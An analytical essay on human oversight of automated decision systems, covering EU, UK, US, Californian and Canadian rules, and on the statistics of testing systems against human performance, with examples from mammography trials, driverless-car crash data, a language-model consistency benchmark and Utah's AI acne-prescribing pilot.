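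Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs record what the reviewer did with each output, a deployer could calculate how often she overrides the system. To calculate what share of the system's errors she catches, the deployer would also have to establish which outputs were wrong.

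The most specific rule on reviewers concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21% of the false matches at the strictest setting. If two such reviewers made unrelated mistakes, both would accept about 4% of the false matches. The share would probably be higher in practice because their mistakes would tend to overlap, but a second check should still help.

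EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. These are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

### The amendments of July 2026

Few of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 and the accuracy duty in Article 15, but did not change what the oversight duties require. For systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Legislators blamed the delay on late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

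Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to release products early and avoid significant changes afterwards. The original Act gave systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits offices, until August 2030 to comply.

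The Commission can also exempt AI in certain products from parts of Articles 14 and 15 if the safety law for those products already gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to decide which exemptions to make.

The amendments went further on AI literacy, the general knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. Article 4 covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to oblige providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since late July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and a new sentence adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union explained that the old duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

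An employer can now comply with Article 4 by offering a course, whether or not anyone learns from it. That seems reasonable for most office software. For high-risk systems, the stricter Article 26 will still require competent overseers, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, Article 4 is the only training duty in the Act that applies to those systems.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make the same complaint about the delay.

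### When a decision counts as automated

Privacy laws give people rights against automated decisions. Whether those rights apply depends on how much a human reviewer must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then she can usually ask for a human to intervene. The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve automated decisions without reviewing them, so European privacy regulators have said that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice limited this loophole further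 in 2023, when it held that a credit agency makes an automated decision if it produces a score that lenders rely on heavily, even though a lender formally decides.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's inherited version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, describing the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may now make many more significant decisions by machine alone, but they must inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request.

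The new law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft released for consultation in March, is meant to help organisations work out which of their decisions fall under the rules. According to Chambers' summary for employers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome.

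In Britain, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the regulator spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective oversight.

Under these definitions, a job applicant rejected by software can demand an explanation and a human review, but loses those two rights if a recruiter looked at the rejection just long enough for her involvement to count as "meaningful". This is true even if she reviewed it poorly and the software was wrong. The employer therefore benefits from having a reviewer whether or not she catches any errors.

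California defines human involvement more fully. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making technology cover businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. To stay outside the rules, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The first condition makes the reviewer's knowledge part of the legal test, which neither Article 22 nor its British replacement does explicitly. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules do not bind government agencies, such as a state benefits office.

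Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to first rate a system's likely impact on a scale of four levels, with stricter rules at higher levels. At the two highest, people must intervene at specific points, and "the final decision must be made by a human". For training, staff need only documentation at the second level, but must complete courses at the third. At the fourth, they must repeat the courses, and the department must verify that they have done so. This check does not establish whether a reviewer can spot a bad output.

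In the United States, the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which roughly means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, arrange suitable human oversight and offer those affected a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and senior officials can grant waivers. The memorandum addresses both the reliability of systems and the training of the people who oversee them, but it doesn't require systems to be as reliable as humans or overseers to catch a minimum share of errors.

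| Rules | Standard for the system | Standard for the reviewer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, section 2 | As safe as careful and competent drivers, or safer | None in this section | Not in force as of August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 26 | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the provider declares | Competence, training, authority and support | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
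| EU AI Act, Article 4 | None | Employer supports AI literacy | In force, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None | More than a token gesture | In force |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | None | Meaningful involvement | In force since February 2026 |
| California's rules | None for reviewed decisions | Can interpret the output, considers other information, can change the decision | Existing users must comply by January 2027 |
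| Canada's directive | Testing for bias before launch | Human makes the final decision at high impact levels, with training | In force for federal departments |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing before use | Training and suitable oversight | Agencies' deadline passed in April 2026 |

Only the British vehicle law measures the system against people, and it is also the law with the least to say about a reviewer.

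### The charge that oversight gives cover to bad systems

The fullest criticism of these rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

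He sorted them by the principle each relied on. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including all ten documents on risk scores, stressed that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None defined the term precisely, but together they suggested that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the system.

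Green argues that the experimental evidence supports none of these approaches. Judges and social workers already make the final decision in most of the controversial cases, so a ban on solely automated decisions does not cover them. Officials with discretion often override good advice and follow bad advice. The third group describes a reviewer who understands the system and resists its influence, but such reviewers are very hard to produce.

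Some of the guidance he found also treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign that the human is rubber-stamping its outputs. This is a poor test, because a low override rate is worrying only when the system is often wrong. If a system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would override 1% of its outputs. A regulator who expected 10% would be asking the reviewer to overturn at least 9 correct decisions in every 100.

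Green's second and more serious charge is that a promise of oversight leads people to accept flawed systems they would otherwise have rejected. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and answered them by pointing to the judge's discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, and then it needs to be good enough to do so.

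Human oversight also shifts blame for a system's errors from the organizations that make or buy it to the people who use it. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, the technology companies involved blamed the system's users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but they had not chosen to buy the system. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm just a "second opinion".

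Green shows convincingly that officials use oversight as a defence, but not how many systems they would have abandoned without it, which would be difficult to find out. Some agencies would surely have gone ahead with no reviewer. His criticism is also strongest for systems that are unjust however accurate they are. Green points out that a perfect reviewer would only make it harder to argue against a surveillance tool that an agency should never have adopted.

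### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green would put the burden of proof on agencies by requiring them to publish a two-part written justification before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

The first part is about whether to use the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, it depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous and open tests. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the decision can rely mainly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. They should also do so in mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

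For the second part, the agency would need to show through experiments that people can oversee this particular system. It would test members of the public first, because they are cheap and easy to recruit, and then the officials who would use the system. It would also need a plan to keep monitoring those officials afterwards, in case they become complacent. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the proposal. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

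This plan joins the two safeguards by testing the person and the system together and comparing the result with what people achieve alone. Its weak point is that an agency that cannot prove a combination works carries on with unaided officials, and Green does not ask it to prove that those officials work either. Woods would object that the algorithm might make fewer mistakes than they do. Small agencies might also lack the money for two rounds of experiments, though they could share results with others that use the same system for the same job.

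The legal scholar Johann Laux has likewise called for mandatory tests of human oversight, but such tests are hard to design. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional ways of testing compliance do not easily fit duties like those in Article 14. An inspector can quickly check that a system has a stop button and that its reviewer has a training certificate, but this reveals little about whether the reviewer catches errors. Watching reviewers at work reveals much more, but it is expensive and the inspector must repeat it for each setting.

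Ordinary files would contain too few errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a system is right 99% of the time, 1,000 files contain about 10 errors. If a reviewer caught six of them, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate would run from about 26% to 88%. A useful test would therefore need many deliberately planted errors, and it should also report how often she wrongly overrides the system.

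The EDPS offers regulators something less formal, a list of twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers wrong. Two concern the technology: that a system will only ever meet the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand over to a person when it gets into difficulty. Seven concern how people and systems interact:

- automation does not influence human judgment;
- no decision is automated if a human supervises;
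- operators have the authority to decide;
- people and machines do better together;
- operators have the means to override the system;
- explanations improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a system's defects.

The last three are about the operators themselves, who supposedly know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority and training, and Article 14 requires a way to override the system. Article 14 also relies on tools that help overseers interpret an output, but the European Data Protection Supervisor warns that a tidy explanation of routine cases can make people too confident in unusual ones, where oversight is most needed.

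No article of the EU AI Act deals with the intentions of the people who oversee a system. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff who checked automated debt notices had the power to stop a wrong one, but their managers set targets for the number of notices issued. These staff could all have held training certificates and met the wording of Article 26, unless a court interpreted "the necessary support" as ruling out such targets.

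### Review as a right

Some people would keep human review even if it did not make decisions more accurate. Reuben Binns, whose work Green cites, argues that individual justice needs human judgment wherever a decision involves ethics or context. An algorithm treats an applicant as it has learned to treat people whose recorded details resemble hers. If she cannot supply a landlord's letter because she fled a violent home, she may need to explain that to someone who can recognise it as a reason. People also tend to find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising, and they cannot contest a decision properly without notice or a chance to object.

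Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine may serve them better. His argument is persuasive where human decisions are slow, biased or both. But a hearing and an accurate first decision are separate benefits, and an agency can offer both by letting the machine decide and a person hear objections. British law now broadly allows this. The agency cannot fairly cite the hearing as proof that its system makes few mistakes.

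Review on request can also improve accuracy where routine review would reduce it, because people are more likely to appeal when a decision was wrong. Suppose a system handles 10,000 applications and wrongly refuses 100 eligible families, making no other errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct decisions would introduce more errors than she corrected if she checked every file. If she saw only appeals, and 60 of the wrongly refused families appealed along with 240 that were correctly refused, she would correct 36 decisions and wrongly overturn about 5.

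Green objects that relying on such a right puts the work on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review. In the example, 40 eligible families never appeal and go without the benefit.

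## Testing a system against human performance

A benefits office or hospital that wants to compare a system with people must first choose the people. It then needs cases with known answers, usually more than it expects.

### Which people to compare with

The natural baseline is how well the people who do the job now perform under normal working conditions. They get tired, so a test that gave benefits specialists a quiet room and a whole morning for ten files would overstate how well they usually do the work. Putting several people together doesn't reliably help. Coglianese and Lai cite research in which groups exaggerated whatever bias their members shared.

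Measuring people under normal conditions has a drawback too. If an office has cut its staff until each specialist has four minutes per file, almost any software will look good by comparison. Testing the specialists twice, once at their usual pace and once with enough time, would be more informative. If they beat the software only when they have enough time, the office can see that hiring more people is an alternative to buying the software.

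The baseline can also be one person or a team. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two readers examine each mammogram, and a panel settles many of the doubtful cases. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system on stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. The team came from Google, NHS trusts and universities. These are the shares of women whom each would have called back for more tests:

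| | All women | Women at their first screening |
|---|---|---|
| Google's system | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| First reader alone | 5.5% | 11.8% |
| Final human decision | 4.0% | 8.5% |

Among women at their first screening, the system recalled about 40% fewer than the first reader, but only 16% fewer than the full team of readers and panel. Among all women, it recalled 18% more than the first reader and over 60% more than the full team. The right comparison depends on how the hospital plans to use the system. A single reader is a fair baseline if the system will replace one of two readers, but a system that will decide alone should be compared with the full team, because no woman is recalled or reassured on the first reader's opinion alone.

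The system also found more cancers than either reader or the team, including 54% of invasive cancers against the team's 46%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that double reading in Germany detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers.

The experience of the people tested matters as well. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that play visual games, draws on three benchmarks that tested different kinds of human player. One recruited 106 people online and gave them two minutes per game. Another used two computer science graduate students, a novice and an "expert" who had studied the rules and practised the controls. The third, ARC-AGI-3, tested 486 members of the public on games they had never seen. It counts how many actions people needed to complete a level, but includes only those who completed it. If seven players out of ten give up, the software is compared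 only with the other three. Leaving out the benefits specialists who got a file wrong would overstate human reliability in the same way.

### When the right answer is in dispute

A test needs an answer key, and in many jobs people write the key. In the Google study, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues followed women for 39 months so that they could count cancers that appeared before the next screening or were found at it, as well as those found at the original screening. By that count the system detected 54.1% of cancers and the first reader 43.7%. When they counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the system detected 91.3%. The second figure is much less useful because human readers had found all of those cancers. An answer key limited to what people found can show which of those findings the software misses, but not whether it finds anything they missed.

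Waiting for the outcome is the best remedy, but sometimes the decision prevents it. Coglianese and Lai cite research suggesting that algorithms could reduce the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42% without raising crime. To reach such a figure, researchers have to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. A benefits office has a milder form of the problem. It may discover that it overpaid someone, but it may never learn that it wrongly refused a family if the family doesn't come back.

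In other work, no later event shows whether a decision was right. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews more than a century of evidence that examiners disagree when they grade the same essay or oral exam. In one British medical examination, the examiner's strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In a computing study, 28 graders using the same marking scheme hardly agreed with one another, and individuals were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. Training graders does not eliminate the disagreement. Testing software's accuracy against one such grader would therefore mostly measure whether it matches that grader's habits.

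One way round this is to treat the software as an extra member of the panel and check whether it agrees with the others as well as they agree among themselves. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) does this for an automated judge of images. Four people scored 168 images without seeing the judge's scores. Agreement was measured by weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Pairs of people averaged 0.53. The judge's agreement with each person ranged from 0.53 to 0.58, so by this measure it agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other.

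The judge also reached 0.73 agreement with the majority view of the four people, higher than any two of them reached with each other. This comparison favors the software more than it appears to, because a majority view averages out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than a single person's view, so the pairwise figures are a fairer test.

However, measuring only agreement cannot show that an agency's software is better than its staff. A system that repeated a mistake shared by the whole panel would score well, while one that corrected it would lose points. The agency could pay senior specialists to investigate a sample of disputed files properly, by calling the employer or requesting the missing document, and then score both the software and the staff against their findings.

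### How much worse is acceptable

A non-inferiority test checks whether a system is worse than the human baseline by no more than a margin fixed in advance, since no test can prove that a system and a group of people are exactly equally good.

Suppose specialists decide 90% of files correctly, and the office would tolerate software that is up to 3 percentage points worse. The office gives one random group of files to the specialists and another to the software, subtracts the specialists' accuracy from the software's, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference. The software passes if the whole interval lies above −3 points.

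The number of files depends on the two mistakes the office wants to avoid. It might pass software that is really 3 points worse, and it allows itself a 2.5% chance of that. It might also fail software that is really as good as the staff. If it wants an 80% chance of passing such software (statisticians call this 80% power), the standard formula for the size of each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.03² ≈ 1,570

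The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 2.5% and the 80%. The middle term reflects how much results vary by chance when each side is right 90% of the time. The office therefore needs about 1,570 files for the specialists and the same number for the software. With groups of that size, the interval extends about 2.1 points either way, so software that scored 0.8 points below the specialists would still pass.

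The margin has far more influence on the result than its place in the small print suggests. Because the formula squares it, a margin a third as wide requires nine times as many files. A margin in percentage points also becomes more lenient as people get better:

| Accuracy of both sides | Margin | Extra errors the margin permits | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 points | 30% more | about 1,570 |
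| 90% | 1 point | 10% more | about 14,130 |
| 99% | 3 points | four times as many | about 170 |
| 99% | 0.3 points | 30% more | about 17,270 |

In the third row, an office could approve software after only 170 cases per group, under a rule that lets the software make four times as many errors as the office's staff.

Google's study has a less extreme version of this problem. It set a margin of 5 percentage points for both sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). The first readers cleared 95.2% of healthy women and wrongly recalled 4.8%. A system that cleared just over 90.2% would have wrongly recalled about twice as many and still been within the margin. Google's system did much better, at 94.3%, but that still means about 1,000 more false alarms than the first readers among some 114,000 women. "Non-inferior specificity" correctly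 describes this result, but a patient could easily misread the term.

An office can save effort by testing people and software on the same files. The number of files needed then depends on how often one is right and the other wrong. If this happens in 10% of files, with people right in half of those and software right in the other half, the office needs about 870 files instead of two groups of 1,570. The results also show how much the errors of people and software overlap.

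A superiority test is stricter because the whole interval must lie above zero. Software that is only as good as the staff will nearly always fail, however many files the office uses. If the software is really right 93% of the time and the staff 90%, the office needs about 1,350 files per group for an 80% chance of showing that the software is better at all. Supporters of the better-than-human threshold want considerably fewer errors, so their test needs a margin above zero. If the software is really 7 points better, at 97% against 90%, the office would need about 2,340 files per group to show that it is at least 5 points better. A large agency could manage these numbers, so cost alone is a weak excuse for adopting a system without any test.

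### From stored mammograms to live screening

Testing on stored cases is quick and cheap, and researchers can find out how each case turned out before running the software on it. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues could use images from 2015 and 2016 because the cancers diagnosed later were already on record. They could also simulate replacing the second reader with the software, and calculated that readers would spend 32% less time and screening would detect about 18% more cancers.

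Such a simulation assumes that people will behave as they did before. The readers in 2015 did not know that an AI system would be their partner, and a reader who does know may relax or defer to it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a paper on the GEMINI trial, states more generally that studies of historical images are limited in what they can show about how AI will affect practice.

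Conditions can also change. In the second part of the Google study, the system read new mammograms at 12 London sites in 2023 without affecting anyone's care. The team had used older images to set the system's threshold, the level of suspicion at which it recommends a recall. At one of the two screening services, the system recommended recalling 11.3% of women, while first readers recalled 3.8%. At the other, the rates were 12.3% and 5.3%. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues reset the threshold after a few weeks, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still well above the human readers' rates.

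The system still distinguished suspicious images from ordinary ones as well as before, by the standard measure, but its scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer meant the same thing. A hospital that had relied on the excellent results from stored images would have called back two or three times as many women as its readers did. Because the trial was silent, the error did not cause any patients needless worry.

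Researchers need a randomized trial to learn what happens when the software does affect care. The largest in breast screening is MASAI, which a Swedish team ran with about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. For the other half, AI software gave each examination a risk score. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest score, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

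The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one. They are a good test because they do not depend on any reader's judgment at the time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The team had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, a ratio of 1.20. The upper confidence limit was just below that, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly.

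The interval also includes 1, so chance could explain the entire difference. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless announced that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, which the trial did not establish. Although the trial was large, its main result rests on roughly 175 interval cancers, about 82 in one group and 93 in the other.

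Other results from MASAI are firmer. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both groups had a specificity of 98.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports 6.4 and 5.0 for the full trial, a clearly significant difference. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings with AI.

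MASAI is strong evidence for that way of working, but it does not show that the software is as reliable as a radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every examination. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer because Dembrower and colleagues had software and two radiologists read the same women's mammograms. One radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The software alone found 2% fewer (confidence interval 7% fewer to 4% more), which was within the margin the trial allowed. The trial could count only cancers that at least one of the three had flagged, so the comparison leaves out any that all three missed.

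Even a good trial shows only how a particular product performed at a particular time. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers the two were practically identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%. This update was an improvement or at worst no change, but nobody could have known that without running both versions on the same images. By the time a trial has followed women for two years, its software is likely to be out of date, and each new version will probably get no more than a quick comparison on stored cases.

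### Rare harms and driverless cars

Some failures are too rare for any trial of this kind. A system that has worked *n* times without a serious failure may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*. So after *n* cases without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For example, after 300 files without a serious failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

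American roads have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to drive that far. Showing that the cars are at least twice as safe would take 600 million miles. One fatal crash along the way, whoever caused it, would raise the 300 million to about 474 million.

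The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same throughout. A company that updates its software every few weeks is adding together miles driven by different systems. Most of the updates presumably make the cars safer, but a bad one could go unnoticed among hundreds of millions of good miles.

Researchers therefore count less serious crashes, which happen often enough to compare. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, did this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. They compared 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to the end of January 2025, with human driving in the same places and on similar roads. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were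 96% less frequent, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

A difference this large is hard to attribute to chance, but it doesn't establish that deaths are also lower. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, 56.7 million miles would only show that their rate was below about 5 per 100 million miles, which is five times the human figure. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since the same kinds of collision cause both, but this is an inference.

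Field records also lack what makes MASAI convincing, because nobody randomly assigned trips to driverless taxis or human drivers. Human drivers often leave minor crashes unreported, whereas American regulators require driverless companies to report theirs, so a raw comparison can make the driverless cars look worse than they are. But the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, which makes the driverless cars look better than they would beside the "careful and competent" driver of the British standard.

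Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared Waymo's insurance claims with two human baselines in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* They counted only claims for which the driver or company was liable, which leaves out many crashes that somebody else caused. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two injury claims, 92% fewer than the roughly 26 that human drivers in general would have had. It had 90% fewer than people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment. The stricter baseline made little difference because the gap was so wide.

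Waymo helped produce both comparisons, just as Google helped produce its mammography study. The studies still deserve consideration, since companies hold much of the data and the Waymo crash reports are public. But a regulator would want outsiders to repeat the calculation, particularly the adjustment for crashes that people do not report.

### What an average conceals

A system can match human performance overall and still do worse than humans for a particular group. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues checked for this by age, ethnicity, breast density and neighbourhood, and saw no worrying pattern, but the system failed the non-inferiority test for sensitivity in two groups. Among women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, it detected 7 percentage points more of the cancers than the first reader did, but failed because the interval was so wide, from 10 points fewer to 24 points more.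 Among women of mixed ethnicity, it detected about 5 points fewer, and the interval extended to 16 points fewer.

The second group had 1,132 women. At the study's average rate, that is about 20 cancers, so one missed cancer changes the share detected by 5 percentage points. Even a study of nearly 116,000 women was therefore too small to show whether the system works for this group, and a hospital would have to combine records from several screening programmes to get a better estimate. Results also varied by equipment. The system recalled 10.9% of women on one newer scanner model, against 6.3% on the older model from the same manufacturer.

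An average can also hide inconsistency, which has become a central question for language models because the same model may answer the same question differently on a second try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026; a different Kelly, also at Google) measured this inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each containing four slight variations on the same task.

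The team tested 18 models and scored them in two ways. The ordinary score is the chance of being right on a single try. The stricter score is the chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 right answers out of 16. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on whole families. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%, so the gap between the two models was less than 7 points on single tries but 29 points on whole families.

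Part of that growth occurs because small risks add up over 16 tries. If the top five models, which averaged about 97% on single tries, had been equally likely to fail on every question, they would have got only about 60% of families entirely right. They actually averaged 85.8%, so their errors cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

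An overseer can learn that a model always miscounts overlapping objects and check those cases herself. She can learn much less from a model that reads the same payslip correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. The benchmark results would also give her little basis for generalising, because a model's failure on one question in a family only weakly predicted failure on the other three. Her own sense of difficulty would mislead her too. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects, which people found easy.

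Some failures are less harmful than the score implies. *Humanity's First Exam* counts a refusal to answer as a failure, and refusals lowered Opus 5.5's score for whole families by 4.4 points. In a benefits office, software that refused to answer could pass the file to a specialist, and the applicant would lose only time.

The benchmark also has a human baseline, which again raises the problem of choosing one. Four people answered an original question from each family, without calculators or web searches. They were right 80.3% of the time on all 315 candidate questions. The team then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that were flawed or ambiguous. This selection raised their accuracy to 90.8% on the remaining 136. The team also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Both choices favored the people,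 but the best models still beat the average person on single tries.

Each person answered each question once, so there is no human figure for getting 16 out of 16. If people were right 90.8% of the time and their errors fell at random, they would get 16 out of 16 for only about 21% of families. The true figure is surely higher, since people's errors cluster too, but it is unlikely to be near 100%, because examiners contradict their own earlier marks. A fair test of consistency would give the specialists and the system some of the same files again a few months later, under different names, and compare how often their decisions changed.

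### Utah's acne pilot

If a trial is too slow and stored cases are too artificial, a regulator can let a system start work under close supervision and relax that supervision as evidence accumulates. Utah is doing this with Nolla Health's software, which prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The pilot began in October 2026 and will run for a year. The software can choose only from approved topical treatments, using photographs of the face and structured medical information, and it does not treat severe acne.

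ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which supervision decreases in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the software prescribes by itself and a physician does a daily review of its decisions afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a sample each week.

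By the rule of three, if the first 100 prescriptions include no serious mistakes, the rate of serious mistakes is probably below 3%. If the next 500 are also free of them, the rate is probably below 0.5%, or one patient in 200. That may be reassuring enough for an acne cream, since most mistakes would mean a rash or a treatment that does nothing. For a drug that could kill, that rate would be far too high, and the same staged design would need tens of thousands of patients.

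Ordinary mistakes are easier to count. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. If physicians disagreed with 4 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% interval for the true disagreement rate would be about 1% to 10%. If they disagreed with 20 of 500, it would be about 2.5% to 6%. The second stage could therefore distinguish a 4% disagreement rate from a 10% rate, which the first stage could barely do.

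None of the three stages compares the software with physicians who work without it. Two dermatologists might agree on an acne treatment 99% or 85% of the time, and the software's 96% is a good result only in the second case. A physician who sees the software's choice first may also approve a treatment that she would not have chosen herself. The company's chief medical adviser belongs to the team of physicians that oversees the pilot, so the reviewers are not independent of the company. Utah could address these problems at modest cost by asking independent dermatologists to choose treatments for a few hundred of the same cases from the photographs and notes, without seeing what the software prescribed. If the software and the dermatologists were each right about 96% of the time, a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin would need about 670 cases per group, or fewer if both judged the same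 cases.

The last stage is the weakest for finding rare problems, although it may cover the most patients. If a physician reviews 20 prescriptions a week and one in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, she would come across a serious mistake about every 50 weeks, which is nearly the length of the pilot. Patients and pharmacists would probably bring such a mistake to light sooner by complaining.

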